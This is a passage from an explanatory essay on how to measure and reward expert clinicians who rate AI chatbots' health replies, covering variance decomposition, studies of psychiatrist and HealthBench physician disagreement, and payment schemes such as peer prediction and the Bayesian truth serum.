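The second clinician gave reply 2 a score of 2. The overall average is 3.25, reply 2 scores 0.25 above average, and this clinician scores 0.5 below average, so her expected score is 3. Her actual score is 1 point lower, and that difference comes from her reaction to this particular reply. Subtracting the expected score from the actual score gives 1 or −1 for each score of replies 2 and 3, and 0 for the rest.

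The squares of these leftovers add up to 4. The developer divides this by 3, which is (4 − 1) × (2 − 1) for four replies and two clinicians, to get a leftover variance of 1.33. The replies' averages have a variance of 1.58, but this includes some leftover variance. Each average covers two scores, so the developer subtracts half of 1.33 and gets 0.92 for real differences between replies. The clinicians' averages have a variance of 0.5 and cover four scores each, so subtracting a quarter of 1.33 leaves 0.17 for strictness. Differences between replies therefore account for 38 per cent of the variance, strictness for 7 per cent and the leftovers for 55 per cent.

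The calculation works because both clinicians scored every reply. Other designs separate less.

| Design | What the developer can separate |
|---|---|
| One clinician per reply, with replies assigned at random | Strictness from everything else |
| A different panel for each reply | Differences between replies from everything else |
| Every clinician scores every reply once | Replies, strictness and leftovers |
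| Every clinician scores every reply, and some replies twice | The same, with the leftovers split into lasting and passing reactions |

### Why experts need to judge some items twice

The second clinician may have marked reply 2 down because it breaks a rule she cares about, or because she was tired. A fuller equation has a term for each:

$$X_{srt} = \mu + a_s + b_r + c_{sr} + e_{srt}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_s$ is the effect of item *s*, $b_r$ is the strictness of rater *r*, $c_{sr}$ is the rater's lasting reaction to that item, and $e_{srt}$ is anything particular to occasion *t*. If a rater scores an item only once, the data cannot separate *c* from *e*, and adding more items or raters does not help. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) acknowledges this problem in a much larger design, which varied five things at once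 but had only one observation for each combination.

When a clinician scores a reply again, the lasting terms cancel out of the difference between her two scores. If the passing parts are independent, the difference has twice the variance of *e*, so the developer can estimate that variance as half the average squared change. Suppose the clinicians rescore the four replies a month later. If six of the eight scores stay the same and two move by one point, the average squared change is 0.25 and the passing variance is about 0.13. Almost all of the 1.33 is then lasting. If four scores move by one point and four by two, the passing variance is 1.25, and almost none of it is lasting. The first round of scores is identical in both cases. (Eight scores would be far too few in practice.)

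Repeating a questionnaire can separate lasting differences between people's answers from passing ones. In *Distinguishing between enduring and dynamic concussion symptoms*, 145 people answered 16 questions about their symptoms on three occasions. Lasting differences in which symptoms particular people reported made up 19.8 per cent of the variance, and passing ones made up 40.8 per cent. With only one occasion, the two would have formed a single leftover of about 61 per cent, with no way to tell that a third of it was lasting.

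Repeated ratings are easier to interpret for chatbots' replies than for live performances. *Increasing dependability of caregiver implementation fidelity estimates in early intervention* found that 42.2 per cent of the error variance came from caregivers ranking differently on different occasions, and only 0.7 per cent from differences in the raters' strictness. The caregivers may really have done better on one day than another. A stored reply stays the same, so any change in its score comes from the rater or the conditions of rating.

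However, a changed score sometimes reflects a new reading of the task rather than momentary noise. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated with their own old ones at 0.58 and 0.42, but with each other at 0.68. They had moved towards a shared reading of the task, which random slips would not produce. Some parts of a judgment can also be more stable than others. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled them, then repeated the task months later. The expert cut the texts in similar places but labelled the segments differently. A developer should therefore check self-consistency separately for each factor on a scale.

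Raters can disagree with each other even when their own judgments are stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were. Agreement between raters was low (alpha between 0.33 and 0.61), but every repeated score was within one point of the original, even with the two answers in reverse order. Staying within one point is a lenient test on a five-point scale, so this only suggests that the raters' differences were lasting.

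### Lasting differences that are still mistakes

A lasting reaction can also be a lasting mistake. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate what a rater believes about an item from how reliably her rating expresses that belief. In slightly simplified notation, the answer that rater *r* considers correct for item *s* is

$$T_{sr} = T_s + \delta_{sr},$$

where $T_s$ is the shared interpretation and $\delta_{sr}$ is her own lasting departure from it. Three kinds of error can then come between her belief and her rating. The item may be hard for everyone, the rater may have a stable tendency to get such items wrong, or something may distract her that day.

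In one of their examples, two people both consider sarcasm offensive, but one of them regularly fails to notice it, so their labels differ every time even though their standards are the same. Repeated ratings would not reveal the mistake, but a second-round review might.

Chew and colleagues tested the framework on VariErr, the dataset whose four annotators later reviewed their own and one another's explanations. The result depended on what counted as an error. When the researchers counted departures from the consensus label, errors varied more by item (a standard deviation of 0.74) than by annotator (0.30). When they counted only explanations later rejected by the annotator who wrote them, errors varied mostly by annotator (1.19) and hardly at all by item (0.05). With only four annotators, the second result might mainly show that some people admit mistakes more readily than others.

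Chew and colleagues also modelled whether each judge accepted each annotator's explanation. They expected that if people held different standards, the variance between the annotators who wrote the explanations and the variance between writer-judge pairs would both be much larger than the variance between items. The estimates were 0.02 for writers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items, which does not fit that pattern. The largest variance, 1.16, came from some judges being harder to satisfy than others. Chew and colleagues nevertheless conclude that individual standards describe the task better than a single truth does.

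The 0.23 may also be too high, because four of the 16 pairs consist of people judging their own explanations. If people favour their own work, that would create variance between pairs even without a shared outlook. Dropping those judgments would be an easy way to check this. Chew and colleagues also caution that two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut. Their estimate of passing noise is even weaker, since it compares two ways of scoring the same label rather than two separate judgments. The distinction between belief and error is still useful, and a developer with better data could apply it to experts.

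### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues did not use this framework, but their study is a good case to apply it to. They had four language models reply to invented messages from users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. The messages varied in severity and in how directly the user described the problem. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on sample replies. Each then scored all 360 replies on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them, for a total of 8,640 scores.

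| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha | Average from A | Average from B | Average from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
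| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Agreement was poor on every factor and worst on boundaries, which covers whether a reply is clear about the chatbot's role and limits. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4.

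In interviews after the scoring, the psychiatrists described three clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and tended to pass replies that avoided harm. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make someone close the chat. Psychiatrist C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot cannot know, and so wanted it to state its limits openly. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects these outlooks rather than measurement error.

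Across all factors, averaging the ratings of three psychiatrists raises the ICC from 0.269 for one psychiatrist to 0.525, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. But if A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, the average is 3, the score for a reply that has a partial disclaimer and is slightly too directive, even though neither psychiatrist described it that way.

### Testing the claim about outlooks

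Some of the disagreement is clearly systematic. Random variation from reply to reply would mostly cancel out over 360 replies, so it can't explain why C's average for boundaries is 1.69 points below A's. If each psychiatrist had given every reply their own average score for boundaries, the scores would still have differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.69 points. The actual average difference was about 0.77 points, so constant differences between the psychiatrists could account for nearly all of it.

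The claim is much harder to support for the other factors. On active listening, the highest and lowest averages are only 0.40 apart, so most of the disagreement must come from reactions to particular replies. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge, so we can't tell how many of those reactions would recur a month later. The interviews don't resolve this either, because a psychiatrist can hold a coherent philosophy and still score inconsistently.

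A constant gap between raters' scores is enough to make alpha negative. The negative alpha for boundaries therefore doesn't have to mean, as Jafari and colleagues take it to, that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. If the three had given every reply 4, 4 and 2, alpha would be −0.5, although nobody ranked any reply above another. The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, which suggests that the psychiatrists' rankings agreed a little. *MedTutor* (2026) reports a similar case, in which three radiologists had an alpha of −0.228 on one set of teaching materials, but their scores had a correlation of 0.325 and were within one point of each other 94 per cent of the time.

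The split over boundaries also arose partly because the instructions were unclear about whether a reply needed a disclaimer. C gave high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Level 4 of the scale requires a "clear role statement", which seems closer to C's reading. Level 2 covers replies that have no disclaimer and also overstep into diagnosis or treatment. A reply with no disclaimer that doesn't overstep has no obvious place on the scale, and two psychiatrists with the same outlook could easily have given it different scores.

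A better form would ask whether the reply says it comes from an AI and, separately, whether it should have to. All three psychiatrists would probably give the same answer to the first question, and each would need to answer the second only once. The interviews suggest that A and C might well still disagree on the second. Jafari and colleagues worry that more calibration would make experts conform, but this form would record the disagreement without asking anyone to give in.

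The paper's description of C may also be wrong. Jafari and colleagues treat high scores on the harm factors as meaning more harm, and conclude that C found the replies both the most dangerous and the least adequate. But in the scales printed in the appendix, 5 means no foreseeable harm and 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. The psychiatrists saw these descriptions as they scored. If they followed them, C considered the replies the *least* harmful of the three. C's view could still be coherent, strict about disclaimers and relaxed about harm, but it would not be the view that the paper describes. B, who talked about engagement, would have seen the most harm.

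The paper also states that replies about suicide and self-harm divided the psychiatrists more than any other category. But in its table, replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations had the largest average distance from the panel's mean, at 0.602 points, compared with 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. Replies about ADHD had the smallest, at 0.461. Psychosis is dangerous too, so the broader point about high stakes may still hold, but the highest and lowest categories differ by only about a seventh of a point.

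Finally, each outlook had only one representative, so the study cannot separate what psychiatrists with C's outlook have in common from what is peculiar to C. Three people are also too few to show how much strictness varies in the profession. If strictness follows a bell curve, the 95 per cent interval for its variance runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate. That uncertainty matters less to a developer who will use only these three. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* explains that raters count as "fixed" when a study includes everyone its results are meant to cover, and as "random" when others could have taken their places.

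### The HealthBench physicians

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied data with far more raters but very few per item. They analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on replies in OpenAI's collection of health conversations. For each judgment, a physician decided whether a reply met one of 34 criteria. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each a combination of a conversation, a reply and a criterion. Most cases (94.1 per cent) had two raters each, and the rest had three to five. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the cases.

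Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in the yes-or-no labels into three parts. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4 per cent, differences between criteria accounted for 15.8 per cent, and the remaining 81.8 per cent was residual. They describe the residual as individual physicians' reactions to particular cases plus passing noise, and conclude that disagreement is overwhelmingly specific to the case.

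But their model has no term for the case, so the residual also contains real differences between replies. Suppose two physicians judge two replies by the same criterion, and both pass the first and fail the second. The physicians agree completely, but the difference between the replies still ends up in the residual because neither the physician nor the criterion explains it.

The published figures allow a rough correction, which Borgohain and Mariathas do not make. Two physicians judging the same case disagreed about 22 per cent of the time. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the squared difference between their labels is 1 when they disagree and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.22. The variance within a case is half of that, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so about 61 per cent of it comes from physicians disagreeing about the same case, and about 39 per cent comes from differences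 between cases. The criterion can explain at most 15.8 of those 39 percentage points, so at least 23 points of the 81.8 per cent residual are differences between cases on which the physicians agreed.

This still leaves a lot of disagreement, since the same figures imply an alpha of about 0.38. General strictness explains very little of the disagreement, because 2.4 is about 4 per cent of 61. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual patterns lowered the rate of splits by just 0.06 percentage points.

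A physician who is strict about one criterion and lenient about another would have little effect on the 2.4 per cent attributed to general strictness. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for physicians applying particular criteria differently, it accounted for half of the 15.8 per cent previously attributed to the criterion. Such differences may therefore matter about three times as much as general strictness, or the model may not have been able to separate the two terms, which can also produce an even split. Borgohain and Mariathas say that the full model was too demanding to compute.

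### Trying to predict the splits

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for features that would predict which cases split the physicians, and mostly failed. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how often their cases split. Criteria worded as value judgments split physicians slightly more often. A program given the full text of each case predicted splits no better than guessing. Physicians agreed more on clearly good and clearly bad replies than on borderline ones, though this is partly an artifact of measuring quality by the same votes.

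They report that each of their best predictors explains about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. That is low, but with only two judges per case, even a perfect predictor would leave most of the variation unexplained. If every contested case divided the profession 50–50, two physicians would still agree on half of those cases by chance, so 45 per cent of all cases would have to be contested to produce splits on 22.5 per cent. Knowing exactly which cases were contested would then explain only about 35 per cent of the variance in the observed splits. That is the maximum for any mix of cases, provided that the two judges are drawn independently from the same pool. Much of the other 97 per cent is therefore chance, which no feature of the case could predict.

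### Uncertainty that more information could remove

Borgohain and Mariathas compared 8,526 cases. Physicians had separately tagged some conversations as having removable uncertainty, which comes from problems such as missing context or an ambiguous question and could be cleared up with more information. Others had only irreducible uncertainty, where medicine has no settled answer.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Cases with a split |
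|---|---|---|
| Some removable | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only irreducible | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |

The odds of a split were about 2.5 times as high with removable uncertainty as with none, while irreducible uncertainty made no detectable difference. If the missing information caused the extra splits, supplying it would lower the split rate in cases with removable uncertainty from 28.0 to about 13.2 per cent. That would remove roughly 500 of some 1,640 splits, or 31 per cent, which is a large practical gain even though the factor explains 3.4 per cent of the variance.

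The missing information may not be the cause. A criterion about sending users to emergency care suits only some conversations, so the three groups were probably judged on different criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas report no comparison of the groups within a single criterion. Criteria alone account for between 3.6 and 6.9 per cent of the variation in disagreement, enough that they might explain the whole effect. A physician can easily disagree with a colleague about whether a reply "asks for enough context", even if both know exactly what is missing.

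The result for irreducible uncertainty also covers less than it seems to. Two cardiologists may disagree about the best treatment and still agree that a reply states that the evidence is mixed. If the criterion is only whether the reply states this, the data won't show their disagreement about treatment.

### Why the studies differ

Much of the contrast comes from what the clinicians had to judge. Jafari and colleagues asked psychiatrists to score broad qualities such as empathy, so each psychiatrist had to decide what good empathy looks like. The HealthBench physicians checked whether a reply met a written criterion. OpenAI had also built those 34 criteria around behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed, which probably removed many disputes about standards before the judging began.

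The studies also summarise raters differently. Psychiatrists B and C differ by only 0.12 points when their ratings are averaged over all eight factors, but B's ratings are 1.41 points higher on boundaries and C's are about 0.8 points higher on each of the two harm factors. The 2.4 per cent for HealthBench is based on each physician's overall average, which can hide gaps like these, so it can't rule out strong differences in outlook between physicians.

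Jafari and colleagues therefore have good evidence of one lasting disagreement about disclaimers, and Borgohain and Mariathas have good evidence that general strictness is a minor problem in HealthBench. Both findings could be true of the same clinicians. Neither study shows how much of the remaining disagreement would disappear if the experts looked again. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that passing noise could make up 20 to 40 per cent of their residual, but this is a guess from a different task. They base it on a 2017 study in which pathologists who reread the same breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis of atypia only 53 per cent of the time.

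### What to do about each pattern

A developer should look at the variance separately for each factor or criterion, because the remedy depends on the pattern.

| Pattern in the ratings | Likely source | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One rater scores a factor lower on nearly every item | Strictness, or an unstated rule | Ask her what would earn a higher score, and write the rule down |
| Raters react differently to particular items, and repeat their scores | Different standards, or a lasting mistake | Have the raters review their own and one another's reasons |
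| Raters change their own scores when they see an item again | Fatigue or close calls | Shorten sessions, shuffle the items and average more ratings |
| Splits are common where facts are missing | Raters are imagining different users | Supply the facts, or tell everyone to judge without them |
| The items have similar quality | Too little variation between items | Report the raw counts, and don't blame the raters for a low coefficient |

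Subtracting each rater's average works for the first pattern when a strict rater ranks items much as her colleagues do. It would do little for C's scores on boundaries, because 332 identical scores carry almost no information about which replies are better. The developer has to decide whether chatbots must identify themselves as AI and then apply that decision to the replies.

When most of the variation is unexplained, as in HealthBench, the developer should collect repeat judgments before adding more features to its analysis. Having the psychiatrists rescore 50 of the 360 replies would take 1,200 scores, or 14 per cent more work. In HealthBench, ten physicians could judge each of 500 randomly chosen cases twice, which would take 10,000 judgments, about a sixth of the existing number. A statistical model with terms for the case, the physician and their combination could then separate real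 differences in quality from physicians' lasting reactions and from noise.

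## Scoring experts without penalising honest dissent

A data company can also use raters' judgments to grade the raters. The grade may decide whether a clinician earns anything for an item, whether she gets more work, and how much her verdicts count in the training data. If the grade depends on agreement, an expert from a minority school loses money by being honest. She can avoid the loss by giving the answer she expects from her colleagues, and the developer will then find no disagreement to study.

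### How companies accept and pay for work

A company can check work by including test questions whose answers it knows, comparing raters with one another, having a reviewer approve the work, or limiting the time allowed for it. Most of what outsiders know about these checks concerns reviewers and time limits, and comes from workers' accounts.

In 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a former journalist using the name Katya describes a project for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. Several hundred people wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for those answers. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed it. Managers never told Katya whose model she was training. Mercor also requires contractors to install time-tracking software. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, the software checks that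 people work during the hours they bill and don't get an AI to write their critiques.

*Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by circe, gives a more detailed, second-hand account of reviewer approval. It describes R, a student who wrote mathematics questions for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI. Each question needed a single final answer, and other mathematicians on the platform had to approve both the question and the answer. R earned nothing if the model solved the question quickly. Half the tasks were reviews of other people's questions, which paid $25 an hour instead of the advertised $50. The company eventually closed his account for a violation it would not specify.

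The account of the time limits comes from a 2026 report by bianet, a Turkish news site, which interviewed a communications expert under the name Victoria. She said that the client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The grading rubrics kept changing, and her colleagues worried that one poorly rated task could end their contracts. A time limit can penalise dissent even if nobody compares verdicts. If a clinician needs 15 minutes for a routine approval and 25 to justify an unpopular rejection, then under a 20-minute limit the clinician would be paid only for the approval.

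These are a few people's testimonies, so they can't show how common such rules are. They also leave out the most important details, such as how a company turns reviews into a score, what the pass mark is, and whether disagreeing with colleagues lowers the score. Mercor's job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* warns that projects may end early "depending on needs and performance", but a contractor can't tell from that phrase what counts as performance. Nolan writes in *An Existential Threat to Organized Labor's Ability to Help People* that Mercor can cut workers off for any reason. Someone who doesn't know the scoring rules may reasonably decide that it is safer not to disagree with colleagues.

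### What matching pays

None of these accounts shows that a company pays experts for matching a random colleague. But any rule that rewards agreement creates some of the same incentive, and the random-colleague version is the easiest to calculate.

Suppose a clinician earns $10 whenever her verdict matches that of a randomly chosen peer. She thinks a certain kind of reply should be rejected, and 30 per cent of her peers agree. She earns an average of $3 for rejecting such a reply and $7 for accepting it, so honest verdicts on 100 of them would cost her $400.

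Comparing her with the majority of several colleagues makes this worse. A majority of three random colleagues will share her view only 22 per cent of the time, so she earns an average of $2.16 by answering honestly and $7.84 by conforming.

Real batches usually mix contested items with settled ones, which hides the problem. Suppose 80 of 100 replies are settled and 20 are contested, and a careful clinician matches her peers on 95 per cent of the settled ones. If she belongs to the minority school and matches on 30 per cent of the contested ones, her overall match rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 82 per cent. If she belonged to the majority school and matched on 70 per cent of them, it would be 90 per cent. A less careful majority clinician, who matches on only 90 per cent of the settled replies, would score 86 per cent. A company that drops everyone below 85 per cent would keep him and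 lose the careful dissenter.

### Dawid and Skene's error tables

A company can avoid crude match rates by estimating each rater's accuracy statistically. The standard method is still Dawid and Skene's, which assumes that each item has one true answer. It gives each rater *r* an error table, whose entry $\pi^{(r)}_{kl}$ is the probability that she answers *l* when the true answer is *k*. The model also assumes that the raters' answers are independent given the true answer.

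The calculation usually starts from the raters' votes and then alternates between two steps. The first uses the current error tables to find the probability $q_{ik}$ that the true answer to item *i* is *k*:

$$q_{ik} = \frac{p_k\prod_r \pi^{(r)}_{k,x_{ir}}}{\sum_m p_m\prod_r \pi^{(r)}_{m,x_{ir}}}.$$

Here $x_{ir}$ is rater *r*'s answer and $p_k$ is the share of all items whose true answer is *k*. The second step uses these probabilities to update the shares and the tables:

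$$p_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_{ik}, \qquad \pi^{(r)}_{kl} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,x_{ir}=l} q_{ik}}{\sum_i q_{ik}},$$

where *N* is the number of items. When the numbers stop changing, each rater has an estimated accuracy.

Suppose five clinicians judge 100 replies. Three are lenient about direct questions on suicide, two are strict, and none of them makes an accidental error.

| Kind of reply | Number | Three lenient clinicians | Two strict clinicians |
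|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate by both standards | 60 | Accept | Accept |
| Adequate except for the missing question | 20 | Accept | Reject |
| Harmful by both standards | 20 | Reject | Reject |

Majority vote labels the first 80 acceptable. The lenient clinicians' error tables then show no errors, while each strict clinician seems to reject 20 of 80 acceptable replies, an error rate of 25 per cent. For a reply that lacks the question, the score for "acceptable" is 0.8 × 1³ × 0.25², or 0.05. The score for "unacceptable" is zero, because the lenient clinicians accepted none of the replies labelled unacceptable. The probability that the reply is acceptable is therefore 1, and the estimates stop changing. The estimated accuracy is 100 per cent for the lenient clinicians and 80 per cent for the strict ones.

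If a third strict clinician replaces one of the lenient ones, the majority label for the 20 disputed replies changes to unacceptable. The remaining lenient clinicians then appear to accept half of all unacceptable replies, even though their standards haven't changed.

If the two strict clinicians made independent mistakes on a quarter of the 80 acceptable replies, they would both reject about five of them, and each would reject about 15 more alone. But they reject the same 20 and never differ. Agreement this close suggests either a shared standard or a shared blind spot, and the company has to read their reasons to find out which.

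The single-truth assumption is right when something outside the panel settles the answer, such as a dose in a formulary or an allergy in a patient's notes. The model can then do better than a majority vote. Suppose safe and dangerous doses are equally common, and a rater who is right 95 per cent of the time calls a dose dangerous, while two raters who are right 60 per cent of the time call it safe. The odds that the dose is dangerous are more than eight to one (19 to 2.25), though a majority vote would choose "safe". For contested judgments, the company could fit the model within each school, and it would still detect raters who misapply their own school's standard.

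### Settled questions, repeats and reasons

Test questions have the same weakness if the company takes the answer key from a majority vote. With 20 settled questions and a pass mark of 18, an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of passing, while someone who is right 75 per cent of the time has a 9 per cent chance. But if five of the questions are contested and the key follows the majority, an expert who honestly holds the minority view on all five can score at most 15 and will always fail. The key should come from a source outside the panel, and questions that no such source can settle shouldn't be in the test.

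Scoring raters by self-consistency treats strict and lenient clinicians alike, because either can score well by judging a repeated reply the same way each time. Someone who accepts everything without reading it also scores well, so repeated replies work best alongside test questions that include plainly bad replies.

A company can also pay for reasons, asking colleagues whether the reason for a verdict is sound even if they would have voted the other way. Requiring majority approval would bring back the incentive to match colleagues, and in VariErr colleagues doubted many answers that the people who gave them still defended. A safer rule is to refuse work only when a reviewer can point to a specific mistake, such as a crisis line that the clinician overlooked. Reviewers need enough time and pay to do this. If reviewing pays half the normal rate, as in R's account, they have little reason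 to study an unusual argument.

### Paying for a better forecast

Economists have looked for ways to reward honest answers that nobody can check. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed one called peer prediction. The company uses each rater's verdict to forecast a colleague's verdict, and pays the rater according to how good the forecast is. The payment formula must be a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best by giving the probabilities she believes.

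Suppose that half of all replies are good, and that experts accept 90 per cent of good replies and 20 per cent of poor ones. Before anyone votes, a clinician has a 55 per cent chance of accepting a reply. That chance rises to 77 per cent if a colleague has accepted the reply and falls to 28 per cent if a colleague has rejected it. The company pays 2 plus the natural logarithm of the probability it had forecast for the colleague's actual verdict.

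| Clinician's report | Payment if the colleague accepts | Payment if the colleague rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1.74 | 0.52 |
| Reject | 0.72 | 1.67 |

A clinician who finds the reply acceptable expects a score of 1.46 for accepting it and 0.94 for rejecting it. One who finds it unacceptable expects 1.41 for rejecting it and 0.86 for accepting it. Both expect to score higher by answering honestly, even though acceptances are more common.

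However, the payments assume a common prior, meaning that the company and all the raters start with the same beliefs about replies and about one another. A strict clinician may know from experience that 70 per cent of her colleagues will accept this kind of reply, which she would reject. Because she knows she is in the minority, she expects a payment of about 1.0 for rejecting it and 1.4 for accepting it, which gives her a reason to misreport her judgement.

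It also has equilibria that produce no information. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing their own strategy alone. If everyone accepts every reply without reading it, each person earns 1.74 every time, versus an average of 1.44 when everyone is honest. People who talk to each other could easily discover this. Katya's project had hundreds of people in one Slack channel, although circe reports that Outlier forbids its workers to talk to each other on the platform.

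Later mechanisms give raters no reward for blind agreement. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposes paying two raters when they agree on the same item and subtracting a penalty when their answers to two different items agree. Raters who accept everything agree in both cases, so the penalty cancels the payment. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder et al., 2016) extends the idea to questions with more than two possible answers.

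This correction helps the strict clinicians in the 100-reply example, provided there are enough of them on the panel. Two lenient clinicians agree on every reply but would match on 68 per cent of randomly paired different replies, so each scores 1 − 0.68, or 0.32, on average. A strict and a lenient clinician each score 0.80 − 0.56, or 0.24, and two strict clinicians each score 1 − 0.52, or 0.48. A strict clinician with three lenient colleagues and one strict one averages 0.30 whether she is honest or adopts the lenient standard. Under simple matching, conforming would have raised her match rate from 85 to 95 per cent. But if she were the only strict clinician on the panel, she would score 0.24 by being honest and 0.32 by conforming.

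### Prelec's truth serum

Drazen Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people expected. Each expert gives her own answer and predicts what share of her peers will choose each answer. If expert *r* chooses answer *k*, her score is

$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k} + \alpha\sum_j \bar x_j \ln\frac{y_{rj}}{\bar x_j}.$$

Here $\bar x_k$ is the share who chose answer *k*, $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it, and $y_{rj}$ is the expert's own prediction for answer *j*. The positive number α sets the weight of the second part.

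Suppose 30 per cent of a large group reject a reply, but the group's average prediction was that 20 per cent would. Each person who rejected it scores ln(0.30/0.20) = ln 1.5, or 0.41, on the first part. The other 70 per cent accepted it, against an average prediction of 80 per cent, so each of them scores ln(0.70/0.80) = ln 0.875, or −0.13. The second part rewards accurate predictions. Someone who predicted exactly 30 and 70 per cent would score zero on it, and someone who predicted 20 and 80 would score about −0.03 when α is 1.

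The method relies on people's tendency to treat their own view as evidence about other people's views. A clinician who rejects the reply will usually predict more rejections than her lenient colleagues do. She therefore expects their predictions to be too low and her answer to be more common than the group predicted. Her lenient colleagues expect the same of their own answer. One side will be wrong, but given what each clinician knows beforehand, answering honestly gives the higher expected score.

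The formula doesn't favour minorities as such. If everybody knows that the profession splits 70 to 30, the predictions will be right and both answers will score zero, so an expert scores the same whether she is honest or lies. An expert who feels outnumbered may even expect a lower score for honesty. If she believes that 15 per cent of her peers share her view and that the average prediction is 25 per cent, she expects −0.51 for honesty and 0.13 for giving the majority's answer. Like Miller and colleagues, Prelec assumes a common prior, which competing schools of thought may well lack.

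He also assumes a large sample, and a panel of five is far too small. Suppose each clinician has a 20 per cent chance of rejecting a reply, and everyone predicts this correctly. In a large group, both answers would score the same. In a panel of five, a clinician's own vote is a fifth of the total, so her rejection tends to make rejections more common than predicted. Her expected score is 0.49 if she rejects the reply and 0.03 if she accepts it, whatever she thinks of it. Leaving out her own vote doesn't solve this, because sometimes nobody else will have chosen her answer, and her score would then depend on the logarithm of zero, which is undefined.

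*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2012) addresses this problem for yes-or-no questions and panels as small as three. To score an expert, the company takes a second expert's prediction of how likely others are to answer yes. It raises that prediction if the first expert answers yes, lowers it if she answers no, and scores the result against a third expert's answer. The experts still need a common prior, but the company no longer has to know it.

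The truth serum leaves less room for collusion than basic peer prediction. When α is 1, the panel's scores always add up to zero, so the panel can't raise its total by colluding. But some members can still gain at the others' expense by agreeing on an answer and predicting that few people will choose it.

### How the mechanisms did in experiments

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested peer prediction in an online game that people played repeatedly for money. The players learned to coordinate on uninformative reports. Without peer prediction, most players consistently told the truth.

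The truth serum has a better record, at least in large surveys. John, Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed about 2,000 psychologists for *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012). They told one group that honest answers, as measured by the truth serum, would increase a donation to charity. In that group, 1.7 per cent admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6 per cent in the control group. Most respondents probably trusted the researchers' claim that honesty would increase the donation, so the result is little evidence of whether experts would try to manipulate their scores once their income depended on them.

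*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) found that online workers were more accurate when a financial incentive made them think about their peers' answers. Both the truth serum and a simpler rule that punished disagreement had this effect. The study measured accuracy on questions with right answers, where some pressure to conform may be harmless.

None of these experiments involved a panel of three to five professionals who disagreed on principle, so a flat fee for each completed judgment looks like the better choice for contested items. A clinician who earns the same for either verdict has no financial reason to misreport her view. A flat fee doesn't reward effort, though, so the company would still need test questions with settled answers and reviewers who look for specific mistakes.

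### Screening out inconsistent raters

A company might pay everyone equally and then discard the ratings of people whose answers seem unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that developers should check whether a rating expresses any preference before deciding how to combine it with others. Some of their examples are hard to dismiss. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave two requests for dangerous instructions about a nuclear reactor harm ratings of 100 and 0, although the requests differed mainly in wording. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

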